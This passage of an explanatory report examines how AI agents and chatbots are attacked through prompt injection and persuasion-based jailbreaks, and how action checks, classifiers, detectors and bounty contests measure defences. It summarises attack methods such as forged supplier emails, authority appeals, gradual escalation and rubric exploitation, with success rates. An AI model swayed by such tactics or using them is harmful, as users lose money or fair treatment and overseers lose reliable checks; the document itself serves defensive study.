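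Developers also disagree about how closely an action must match the user's instructions. *The Task Shield* (2024), an early defence of this kind, requires each of the agent's steps to contribute to at least one of those instructions. Changing a supplier's record arguably contributes to dealing with the bookkeeper's mail, so it could pass. Auto mode checks whether the user authorised the action, and relevance to the user's goal isn't enough.

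### Which lies stop mattering

An action check makes a lie irrelevant if the lie's only purpose is to get the agent to do something the user didn't request. If the user asked for a summary of their email, forwarding the company's payroll isn't part of that task, even if a message claims to come from the chief executive and describes an emergency. The classifier can block the transfer without reading the message.

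False facts are different. If the user has requested an action, a lie can make that action harmful without making it look any less like what the user requested. The result then depends on how the bookkeeper words her request:

| The bookkeeper's request | The assistant's proposed action | Likely result of an action check |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's mail | Change a supplier's bank details | Blocks it, because she asked only for a summary |
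| Deal with today's mail | Change a supplier's bank details | Depends on whether the check requires a related action or an authorised one |
| Make the change of bank details that finance emailed about | Enter the account number from the email | Allows it, even if the email is forged |

In the last row, the request and the action match exactly. The action is harmful because the finance department didn't send the email, a fact that appears in neither the request nor the action. A stricter check could require the user to type the account number herself, but she would probably copy it from the same email.

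Claude Code's classifier can't trace where such a number came from, because it doesn't read what the agent reads. Tracing the number to an email also wouldn't show whether the email was true, which is what the phone call checks.

### The cost in usefulness

The simplest way to contain an agent is to let it do less. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes an optional ChatGPT setting that limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research, a tool for long online investigations. For many people, these limits would remove the reason for using an agent, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* says that most users don't need the setting.

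Action checks have smaller drawbacks, but they can also interfere with useful work. An agent often has to follow instructions it finds along the way, such as the setup notes for a program the user asked it to install. *No More, No Less* (2026) tested whether command-line agents could follow such useful instructions and ignore irrelevant ones. Existing injection defences largely failed to improve this ability. Task Shield helped only some models, because it relies on the defended model to identify what is relevant.

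Supporters of containment can reply that only the few actions that could do serious harm need strict limits. The bookkeeper's assistant could sort mail, draft replies and match invoices without restriction while the software held back changes to bank details. Most suppliers rarely change banks, so the phone calls would take little of her time.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines this approach with an action check. It works freely inside a sandbox, an environment that restricts which files and networks it can reach, and a separate agent reviews its requests to act outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the arrangement with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four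 of the rejected cases, and the other three ended with a question to the user.

The reviewer reduces interruptions but offers weaker protection. Trębacz and colleagues report that red-teamers found ways to mislead it into approving commands, and they say no one should treat it as a guarantee of security. A fixed limit on payments can't be misled this way, but it may also block an unusual payment that the user wants.

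### Users who approve everything

Many limits end in a request for the user's approval, and people tire of these requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

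Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Still, the drop within sessions is consistent with repeated prompts wearing people down.

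The obvious remedy is to ask users for approval less often. Chrome's agent is supposed to pause before payments, messages and other consequential steps, and a classifier can handle routine decisions. People may also consider larger questions more carefully. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, though this may be because plans give them more to disagree with.

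Fewer prompts won't help if the user has no better information than the agent. The bookkeeper might respond to a prompt about changing the supplier's bank details by opening the email, finding it convincing and clicking "approve". The software should require her to confirm the new account number by phone, and the prompt should show her the old number, the new one and where the new one came from.

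### When the answer itself does the harm

Limits on actions do little when the harm lies in the text of an answer. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot to get weapons information doesn't need it to make a payment, open a link or call a tool. Once the answer appears, the developer has no later step to control.

Supporters of containment can treat the answer itself as a sink and put a classifier in front of it, as Anthropic does with its weapons classifiers. Containment then still depends on a detector, but one that looks for forbidden content instead of deception.

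That reply doesn't cover answers that are harmful because they are false. OpenAI's help page for Lockdown Mode warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file could still cause an incorrect answer, even with the setting on. Suppose the bookkeeper asks her assistant whether the finance department's email looks genuine, and the email misleads it into saying yes. If she then changes the bank details herself, the assistant has taken no action that could be checked.

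The rule requiring a phone call would still protect her if the accounting software enforced it for everyone, including her. But it works only because the fraud requires a payment. If a manager asks an assistant to compare two job applicants and one application contains an injection, the assistant may make a plausible but unfair recommendation. No cap or address check can detect the unfairness. The manager could read both applications herself, but she asked the assistant so that she wouldn't have to.

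## Can manipulation be told apart from honest persuasion?

Limits on an agent's actions can't help in some cases, such as that of the manager comparing two job applicants. In those cases, something has to recognise the manipulation itself, and a classifier can do that only if manipulative text differs from honest text in ways it can learn.

Some researchers expect that attempts to deceive or pressure a model can be recognized from their wording, which may discourage a check or move gradually towards a forbidden subject. Others think manipulation differs from honest persuasion in facts outside the text, such as who sent a message and whether its deadline is real. OpenAI's comparison of input filtering to detecting a lie reflects the second view. Each view could be right about different attacks, since a threat is visible in the text but a false claim may look exactly like a true one.

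### What persuasion does to a model

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques drawn from decades of social science. It classes 31 as ethical, including logical appeal, expert endorsement and storytelling, and nine as unethical, including threats, false promises and misrepresentation. The label depends on whether the technique has negative effects on the person being persuaded, which a classifier can't tell from the wording.

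They then trained a language model to rewrite harmful requests with each technique, and sent 33,600 of the results to GPT-3.5, which had refused every plain version. Logical appeal and authority endorsement were among the most effective, with success rates above 60% for some kinds of harmful content. Threats, the easiest technique to recognise as manipulation, generally did worse. This makes detection harder, because honest people also use the more effective techniques to explain why they need something.

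A second experiment produced the paper's best-known result. For each of 50 harmful requests, the researchers tried one technique after another, each in a new conversation, until one worked or they had used all 40. They called this one trial. Within ten trials, the attacks succeeded on 92% of requests against Llama 2 and GPT-4, and on 94% against GPT-3.5. But ten trials allow up to 400 messages per request. If each message had an independent chance of only 0.63%, the result would be about the same:

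1 − (1 − 0.0063)⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.92.

The real chance per message was probably higher, because three trials were enough to succeed on 88% of requests against GPT-4. Three trials produced no successes against Claude 1 and Claude 2. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

Later work found that persuasion also affects newer models. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested seven principles of persuasion long studied in people: authority, commitment, liking, reciprocity, scarcity, social proof (what other people do) and unity (a shared identity). They asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to synthesise a drug. They report that it complied in 72.0% of conversations that used a principle and 33.3% of control conversations. Shapiro gives the total as 28,000 conversations, a large sample, but two requests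 are a narrow basis for conclusions about harmful requests in general.

The research group now calls that study preliminary. Its follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which reason before they answer. Persuasion again raised compliance across 126,000 conversations.

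The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers count successes. Alizadeh Noughabi, Serbanescu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, applied the same seven principles to 520 harmful requests and tested six open models. Plain requests succeeded 0.8% to 21.4% of the time, and persuasive ones 27.7% to 71.7%. However, each plain request got one attempt, while a persuasive request counted as a success if any of its seven versions worked.

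The extra attempts could explain some of these gains. Llama 3 complied with 20% of the plain requests. At that rate, at least one of seven independent attempts would succeed up to 79% of the time (1 − 0.8⁷), well above the 45.8% measured with persuasion. For Phi-4, the same calculation gives at most about 5%, but the measured rate was 29.4%, so the rewording itself must have helped.

*IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing the success rate per message. Across four Indian languages, persuasive wording raised the success rate by 39.1 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and 31.6 points on Gemma3-4B, but only 11.0 points on Llama-3.1-8B, because that model already complied with many of the plain requests.

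### Taking the persuasion out

Zeng and colleagues also tested defences that existed at the time. Five of them were meant to detect attacks, mostly by altering the message at random and checking how the model's response changed. Attacks on GPT-4 still succeeded for 80% to 88% of requests with these defences in place. None of the five was trained on examples of persuasion, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained classifier could do.

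The researchers left out filters that detect improbable text, because persuasive messages read naturally. Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues' measurements support that choice. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, averaged about 24 for their persuasive requests, compared with nearly 15,900 for attacks that add machine-optimised strings.

Simple changes to the input worked somewhat better. Having another model reword the message reduced the success rate against GPT-4 to 60%, and telling GPT-4 that it was not easily persuaded reduced it to 38%. The best defence was a summariser trained to extract the core request from a persuasive message. GPT-4 saw only the summary, and the success rate fell to 2%. But GPT-4's score on a general test of helpfulness also fell, from 8.97 to 6.65, which suggests that the summaries lost details that honest users had included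 for a reason.

The summariser works because GPT-4 already refuses the core request. If the summariser were applied to the bookkeeper's email, it would leave only a request to update a supplier's bank details, which her assistant has no reason to refuse.

Judging a jailbreak can also require facts outside the text. A user who claims to need information about drug smuggling for police work may be telling the truth, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the harm in such an answer can depend on who receives it. Developers of weapons classifiers restrict the content for everyone, so it doesn't matter whether the user's story is true. A company can't block every request to change a supplier's bank details, because suppliers do change banks.

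### Four tests of detectors

Four more recent studies tested detectors on conversations with chatbots. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a taxonomy of jailbreak techniques helps GPT-5 recognise attacks. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) trained BERT, a small language model often used for classification, and tested it on types of jailbreak missing from its training data. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) studied messages that medical students wrote to simulated patients. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier for attacks that develop over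 many messages.

| Study | Data | Test | Attacks caught | False alarms | New tactics? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giarrusso and colleagues | 1,364 attack dialogues, mostly in Italian | 91 successful attacks | 65.9%, or 78.0% with the taxonomy | No harmless dialogues in the test | No |
| Hawkins and colleagues | 1,483 jailbreaks and 13,735 ordinary prompts | One type of jailbreak held out at a time | 92% to 100% | Overall accuracy of at least 99% | Yes, but some types closely related |
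| Nguyen and colleagues | 2,302 messages from 158 conversations | 281 messages from 11 other conversations in the set | 82% | About 8% of harmless messages | No |
| Hu and colleagues | 98,626 training conversations | 14,038 separate conversations | 92.1% | 2.8% of harmless conversations | Mostly not |

These scores can't be used to rank the detectors because the tests differ too much. The false alarms matter because a detector could catch every attack by flagging everything. Such a detector would have scored 100% on Giarrusso and colleagues' test, which contained only attacks.

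### New examples of familiar tactics

Hu and colleagues provide the best evidence that manipulation can be detected across a conversation. Their classifier summarises each message separately, then examines how the messages relate. When they replaced the second step with an average of the summaries, the share of attacks caught fell from 92.1% to 75.6%, and false alarms rose. The order and direction of a conversation therefore carry information missing from the individual messages. The classifier also did better than Claude Opus 4.7, a much larger model without this special training, which caught 78.3% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 5.8% of the harmless conversations.

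To keep the test separate from the training data, the researchers removed conversations that shared an opening, an ending, or a first or last user message with a training example. That rules out simple memorisation, but the main strategies appear in both sets. For example, some attackers start on a harmless subject and gradually move towards a harmful one, and others hide a harmful request behind an academic or professional purpose.

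Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as a jailbreak only if manipulation led the model to produce harmful content. The classifier can therefore learn from the harmful content as well as from the manipulation. It would have much less to learn from in a conversation that led to a change of bank details.

Nguyen and colleagues' system judges the manner of a message more directly. Language models score each message for professionalism, medical relevance, ethical behaviour and how far it distracts from the task. A second classifier then uses the scores to estimate whether the message is a jailbreak attempt. The best version caught 50 of the 61 jailbreak messages in the test and wrongly flagged 17 of the 220 others.

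In that study, "jailbreak" has a broad meaning that includes students being rude or going off topic. This definition makes sense for a training tool with one narrow purpose, where anything irrelevant to medicine is suspicious. The bookkeeper's email would do very well by the same four standards, adapted to office work. It is polite, relevant to her job and free of distractions, and its request is ethical if the sender is honest.

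Giarrusso and colleagues collected their dialogues from 48 students, who had two hours each to attack an Italian-language model. They then labelled the techniques by hand, using a taxonomy with seven families, one of which is persuasion. Adding the taxonomy to GPT-5's instructions helped it recognise 13 attacks it had missed, but it missed two it had caught before. The researchers had refined the taxonomy on dialogues from the same exercise, so the result doesn't show whether the taxonomy would help with a technique it doesn't include.

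GPT-5 was much worse at naming the techniques, identifying an average of 22% of the correct families without the taxonomy and 26% with it. It could apparently recognise many attacks without identifying how they worked, perhaps by relying on what the user was trying to obtain. If so, its success gives little reason to expect it to detect attacks whose goal looks innocent.

### Tactics missing from the training data

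A general manipulation detector should recognise tactics absent from its training data. Hawkins and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained BERT on every type of jailbreak except one, tested it on the missing type, and repeated the process for five types. It caught every example of two types and 96% of two others. It caught the fewest, 92%, for "ethical appeal", in which the user gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

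These are high scores for unfamiliar types, and ethical appeal is also the type closest to honest persuasion. But three of the other four types belong to one family, in which the user claims that the model has special powers or permissions, so when the researchers held out one of these, BERT still trained on the other two. They attribute the nearly perfect scores on this family to that overlap, and conclude that the more distinct a strategy is, the less likely the detector is to catch it.

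The labels are another weakness. People labelled only a small part of the data, including ten examples of ethical appeal, and other classifiers labelled the rest. The researchers say only that these classifiers were more than 80% accurate. Because of labelling errors, a held-out group may have included prompts of a type that BERT had seen in training, and some prompts of the held-out type may have stayed in the training set.

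The jailbreak prompts also shared vocabulary that had little to do with persuasion. "OpenAI", "guidelines" and "jailbreak" were among their most common keywords. Ordinary prompts also mentioned ChatGPT, but were less likely to mention OpenAI. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that mentions of the model and its rules may be a sign of a jailbreak.

That would help explain how BERT could generalise from one type to another. A user who wants a chatbot to break its rules often has to discuss the rules, whichever argument they use. Someone who writes to the bookkeeper doesn't need to mention an AI, and may not know that one will read the email. The experiment is evidence that classifiers can detect new ways of asking a chatbot to misbehave, but it doesn't test whether they can detect a new kind of lie.

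### When innocent text looks like an attack

A sign of manipulation is useful only if it seldom appears in honest text. But security staff discuss jailbreaks, teachers lead students from simple questions to more specific ones, and a manager may have a real emergency. A classifier that relies on such features may detect many attacks and still be unusable because it also flags honest text.

Hu and colleagues tested a version of their classifier that could compare summaries of the messages but couldn't look back at individual words. It caught 90.8% of attacks, nearly as many as the full version, but wrongly flagged 5.1% of harmless conversations, compared with the full version's 2.8%. They explain that it reacted to the structure of ordinary instructional conversations, which can resemble gradual escalation. Access to the words helped the full classifier tell the two apart.

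The 8,182 harmless conversations in the test included about 1,440 that were deliberately chosen to resemble attacks, such as long technical discussions, polite follow-up questions and talk about security testing. The 2.8% false positive rate covers all 8,182 conversations, so the rate among the look-alikes could be higher. If every false alarm had fallen on that group, its rate would have been about 16%.

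Training on matched harmless examples can remove many such false alarms, as it did for Kale and Vishwanath's probes. But this works only when something in the text distinguishes the harmless example from the attack, and honest and dishonest claims of urgency may read the same.

A developer also can't separate manipulation from honest persuasion by listing suspicious techniques. In Alizadeh Noughabi and colleagues' experiment, authority was the most effective persuasion principle against Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but the least effective against Llama 3. Zeng and colleagues found that the best technique varied with the kind of harmful content. Flagging every appeal to authority would miss many attacks and block a large share of normal office mail, since much of it comes from people with authority.

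### Persuasion in other languages

Mondal and colleagues translated persuasive requests from English into four Indian languages and tested five open models. The average attack success rate was 72.3% in Hindi, 66.5% in Marathi, 66.4% in Bengali and 58.6% in Punjabi, compared with 66.2% in English. Much of Hindi's lead comes from one model trained mainly on Hindi and English. Attacks on that model succeeded 68.3% of the time in Hindi but 23.2% in Punjabi.

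A low success rate may only mean that the model writes the language too poorly to give a useful harmful answer, not that it is safer in that language. When the researchers told the models to answer in English to Punjabi requests about illegal activity, the rate rose from 68.9% to 82.2%.

The most effective technique also varied by language, with authority endorsement first in Bengali, Marathi and Punjabi, and misrepresentation first in English and, narrowly, in Hindi. The researchers translated their requests with Google Translate, so the requests reflect English ways of persuading people and may understate the differences.

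These results concern the models under attack, not detectors, but they give a reason to test detectors separately in each language. Conventions of courtesy and deference differ between languages, so a phrase that sounds pushy in one may be routine in another. A classifier trained on examples translated from English into Punjabi would learn to recognise English-style pressure in Punjabi words, but not necessarily how a Punjabi-speaking fraudster, or an honest Punjabi-speaking manager, would write.

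### Two identical emails

Suppose a supplier changes banks and its clerk emails the bookkeeper with the new account number. A thief gets hold of a similar notice and sends it to another company, changing only the names and the account number. The two emails have the same tone and make the same request, and a reader can't tell from the account number in either one who owns the account.

A classifier that reads only the text must flag both emails or neither, however large the model or its training set.

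Real frauds are seldom perfect copies, so text can still be useful in many cases. How useful depends on how often fraudulent and honest senders choose the same wording. Let F(x) be the share of fraudulent emails with wording x, and H(x) the share of honest emails with that wording. For any classifier that reads only the text,

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ ½ Σ |F(x) − H(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible wordings. The right-hand side is the total variation distance, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It is 0 if both groups write in exactly the same way, and 1 if they never use the same wording.

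The following shares are invented, and group all requests to change bank details into three kinds:

| Wording | Share of fraudulent emails | Share of honest emails |
|---|---|---|
| Discourages a phone call | 30% | 1% |
| Stresses a deadline | 30% | 19% |
| Simply asks for the change | 40% | 80% |

The differences are 29, 11 and 40 percentage points, and half their sum is 40 points. A classifier reaches that limit by flagging the first two kinds, which catches 60% of frauds and wrongly flags 20% of honest emails. An operator who can't accept so many false alarms could flag only the first kind, which would catch 30% of frauds and wrongly flag 1% of honest emails.

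In this example, the text does contain signs of fraud that are worth using. But 40% of the frauds use the plain wording that most honest senders prefer, and a classifier can't catch those without flagging most honest requests too. The limit on what a classifier can detect from the text also depends on how fraudsters write. If they all wrote as honest suppliers do, in the same proportions, that limit would fall to zero.

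The best argument for looking at the text is that a fraudster can drop a particular phrase more easily than they can stop applying pressure. Someone who knows that a phone call would expose the fraud has a reason to discourage it, whereas an honest supplier usually doesn't mind the call. Leaving out the pressure gives the classifier less to detect but makes the call more likely. This trade-off exists only if the company makes such calls, because a fraudster has no reason to write anything suspicious to an assistant that never checks anything.

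### What context could add

A classifier that also sees context may be able to tell apart two emails with identical wording. Using both wording and context in the formula, instead of wording alone, can only raise the limit or leave it unchanged.

Suppose every fraudster copies honest wording, so the wording of an email no longer helps a classifier detect fraud. If 80% of fraudulent emails and 5% of honest ones come from an address the company has never dealt with, a classifier that also receives the address history could still catch 80% of the frauds with a false positive rate of 5%.

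Different kinds of context would help against different frauds:

| Added context | What it can reveal | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier mail from the same address | A stranger posing as a known supplier | The thief has taken over the supplier's account |
| The supplier's usual invoices and payment dates | A request that doesn't fit their dealings | The thief has read the earlier mail |
| The name the bank holds for the new account | An account that belongs to someone else | The thief has opened an account in a similar name |
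| The supplier's answer to a phone call | Whether the supplier asked for the change | The thief controls the phone number or has deceived the supplier too |

These sources are useful because the sender of the email doesn't write them. If the email says that the bank has verified the account, the classifier still has no independent evidence of that.

The job applications are harder to tell apart. An honest applicant and a dishonest one may both claim, in equally persuasive words, to have led a successful project. References or an employment record could show whether the claim is true, but an assistant that has only the two applications can't determine it. If one application also instructs the manager's assistant to recommend its author, that is a sign of manipulation, because applicants have no honest reason to give it instructions.

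### An experiment that could settle it

None of the four detection studies compared honest and deceptive messages that matched in wording, and none tested whether supplying outside facts changed the result. An experiment could do both and also use new tactics.

The researchers would start with honest requests whose facts they can verify, such as a real change of bank or a real deadline. For each one, they would make a deceptive counterpart in which the sender's identity, the deadline or the reason is false. Some pairs would have identical wording. In the others, people with experience of fraud would write the deceptive message and earn a bonus if it fooled an assistant, to encourage them to write as real fraudsters do. Using people instead of a language model would also reduce the risk that a classifier merely learns the model's writing habits.

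They would then leave whole tactics out of the training data. For instance, a classifier might train on false authority and false reasons, and encounter invented deadlines only in the test. The groups would have to be less closely related than Hawkins and colleagues' types, and people would have to check every label. The honest messages in the test would also need real deadlines, or the classifier could succeed by flagging every deadline.

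Researchers would test each classifier twice, once with the text alone and once with the text and a record of facts from sources the sender doesn't control. They would need to train a separate version of the classifier for each condition. A third version could receive records shuffled among the messages, to check that any improvement came from the facts and not just from a longer input.

A simple measure would be the share of pairs in which the deceptive message gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%. With 400 pairs, the 95% margin of error around that value is

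1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) ≈ 0.049,

or about 5 percentage points, so a result of 60% would be clearly better than chance. The researchers should also report how many attacks each classifier catches at a fixed false positive rate on ordinary mail, because a classifier can rank pairs well and still raise too many alarms.

The identical pairs would act as a check on the experiment. A classifier that reads only the text must score 50% on them. A higher score would mean that something else had revealed the label, such as the file's format or the order of the messages, much as the timing of attacks did in AgentDojo.

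The pairs with different wording would then provide the evidence:

| Text alone, new tactics | Text with outside facts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Well above 50% | About the same | The text carries signs that a classifier can learn |
| Near 50% | Well above 50% | The difference lies mainly in outside facts |
| Well above 50% | Higher still | Both contribute |
| Near 50% | Near 50% | The classifier can't use either, or the facts supplied were the wrong ones |

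Whether a classifier can tell manipulation from honest persuasion may well depend on the tactic. Pressure to skip a check might be recognisable from the text even if the training data had no examples of it, while false authority might be undetectable without a record of who sent the message. A developer writing a constitution about manipulation would then know which rules a classifier could learn from text alone and which need access to the company's mail system or supplier records.

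## Do the results hold when the attacker adapts?

A classifier that did well in such an experiment could still fail in use, because a fraudster whose first email is blocked can write another. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of a fixed set of 100 fraudulent emails from last year. A fraudster who learns which ten it missed can send only emails like those, and the same classifier's detection rate then falls towards zero.

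Fixed tests also become less informative over time, because people wrote the attacks to beat earlier systems, and developers may have trained a new defence on the same or similar attacks. Shi and colleagues' adaptive attackers, for instance, did far better against the newer Gemini model than a fixed set of older injections did.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to get past 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

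### What a test should report about its attackers

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. To interpret it, a reader needs to know how skilled the attackers were, what they knew, what feedback they received, how many attempts they had and what reward they were offered.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish between attackers who can inspect everything inside the model, those who can see the scores it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only its final answer. The researchers also assume that attackers know how the defence works and have plenty of computing power. These assumptions are normal in security research, because a test against an ignorant attacker would not show how strong the defence is. A thief targeting the bookkeeper's company might know only that it uses some AI assistant, or might subscribe to the same product and practise on it at home.

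If a detector reveals its score, an attacker can tell that a change helped even though the detector still blocked the message. A thief who emails a company may learn only that no money has arrived. A defence can look strong in a test only because poor feedback hindered one automated attacker, as Shi and colleagues suspected of two of the Gemini defences.

According to Nasr and colleagues, human experts still succeed where existing automated attacks fail. Experts usually expect to be paid, and the payment rules affect what they look for. A contest that pays only for complete success gives them little reason to report partial success.

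### The 2025 contest

Most of this information comes from the first large test of constitutional classifiers against people. Sharma and colleagues ran it through HackerOne, which organises rewards for people who find security flaws. They received 800 applications and invited 405 people, including academics, experienced red-teamers and motivated newcomers. They estimate that 183 took an active part, meaning they sent at least 15 messages and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

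Participants had two months to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They received a description of the system's architecture and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many of the questions it got the model to answer.

Anthropic usually gives the total effort as more than 3,000 hours. The researchers' mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They based it on usage logs and adjusted it using the hours participants reported, but warn that those reports may have inflated the figure.

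To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer the same questions. They used its answers to generate a rubric of the key information for each question, and a language model counted how much of that information appeared in a participant's answer. An answer passed if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's average. For most of the contest, participants who submitted a report learned which of their answers had passed and could then try once more.

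None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions, and nine passed on more than six. When the researchers required answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports. Success depended heavily on the question, with only four reports passing on the hardest and more than 30 on the easiest.

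Sharma and colleagues think the strongest reports mostly exploited the grading rubric, with answers that were much less useful than their scores suggested. This would make the defence look worse than it was, but other features of the contest made it look better. Participants were paid once their answers had half the detail, so they had no financial reason to go further. The prototype also refused far too much ordinary traffic for Anthropic to release it as a product.

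Later studies have tried to grade attacks more carefully. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts against two newer Claude models, with an independent second judgement of every apparent success.

### A week in public

In February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a similar system for seven days. This time there were eight questions about chemical weapons, arranged as levels, and an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 conversations over a combined total of about 3,700 hours.

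Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Results on a fixed test had been better. Sharma and colleagues had tried their chemical-weapons classifiers on a large collection of synthetic attacks, including kinds of attack missing from the training data. The system stopped more than 95% of them, and no single way of transforming the ten questions got answers to all of them. Members of the public, who may not have attacked exactly the same classifiers, took less than a week to find the kind of jailbreak that the collection did not contain.

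Anthropic points out that the demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Someone who wanted to build a weapon would have no grader, and could check an answer only by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and retrain the classifiers once it knew about a weakness.

### Twenty-one serious vulnerabilities

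In their January 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues report red-teaming results for four systems. They count "high-risk vulnerabilities", which are attacks that got passing answers to at least six of eight weapons questions. As in the earlier contest, an answer passed if it earned at least half the score of an unguarded model. The last column of the table was calculated for this report from the paper's counts.

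| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system, with a probe as first stage | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

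Four of the 13 attacks on the oldest design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported an average of 27 hours' work. One attack on the exchange classifier also got all eight answers and took 100 hours. In the bounty programme, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the cascade or for the final system, which faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks.

Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, according to a footnote in the paper, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five in 569,000 covers only the bounty hunters' attempts, so it understates what better attackers could do. The paper gives no comparable expert result for the final system, so it is unclear whether the same people would have broken it too.

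### How firm is the ranking?

The final system appears almost four times as robust as the oldest, but this estimate is uncertain because the final system had only one recorded vulnerability, and that count could easily have been zero or three.

The Poisson distribution describes how much such counts vary by chance. If the true average for a given number of attempts is λ, the probability of exactly n discoveries is

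e^(−λ) · λⁿ / n!.

The exact 95% interval leaves out the values of λ that would make the observed count very unlikely. For a single discovery, the lower limit is the λ at which one or more discoveries would have only a 2.5% chance:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 0.025.

The upper limit is the λ at which one or none would have a 2.5% chance:

e^(−λ) · (1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ ≈ 5.57.

Dividing both by 198 gives a range of 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. The oldest system's measured rate of 0.019 is within that range, so the final system could be far better than the oldest or somewhat worse.

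Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it is worth comparing the two systems directly. Together they had 14 discoveries, and the final system received about 22% of their combined attempts. If the two were equally easy to break, each discovery would have a 22% chance of falling on the final system. The chance that it would get one or none is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15.

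Luck alone would produce a result this favourable about one time in seven. Pooling the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight discoveries in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the oldest, and the same calculation gives a probability of about 0.045. This is modest evidence that the newer designs as a group are harder to break, made a little weaker because the idea of pooling them came after the results. The counts don't support any ranking among the three.

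These calculations also treat discoveries as independent, but a participant who finds one weakness may submit several versions of it. The true uncertainty would then be larger than calculated.

The conditions also changed between tests. For the cascade and the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions with their grading rubrics. They raised the top payment to $35,000, increased rewards for universal jailbreaks and cut rewards for attacks that answered fewer questions. Better guidance probably made participants more effective. Lower pay for partial success may have discouraged some of them from reporting an attack that answered six questions, which would still have counted as a serious vulnerability. The guarded model also differed between some of the systems.

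Even the number of attempts depends partly on the classifier. To exclude people who were using the free access for other work, the researchers counted only messages from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. This count leaves out attackers who rarely trigger the classifier, and a classifier that flags less will leave out more users.

Cunningham and colleagues also report that the first vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find, longer than the first in any other system. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the oldest system had 13 discovered vulnerabilities, any of which could have been found early, while the final system had only one.

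The paper's ranking is still a reasonable guess, since the newer designs closed known gaps. But the numbers better support the claim that bounty hunters found all four systems hard to break. Even the oldest system yielded only about one serious vulnerability in 53,000 attempts.

### One attempt, ten attempts, a hundred

AI agents have done less well against prompt injection when attackers can keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, built a benchmark from expert red-teamers' attacks that had each worked on several leading models. Anthropic published a chart of how often these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for a hundred.

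If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rates would rise faster:

1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38%, and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

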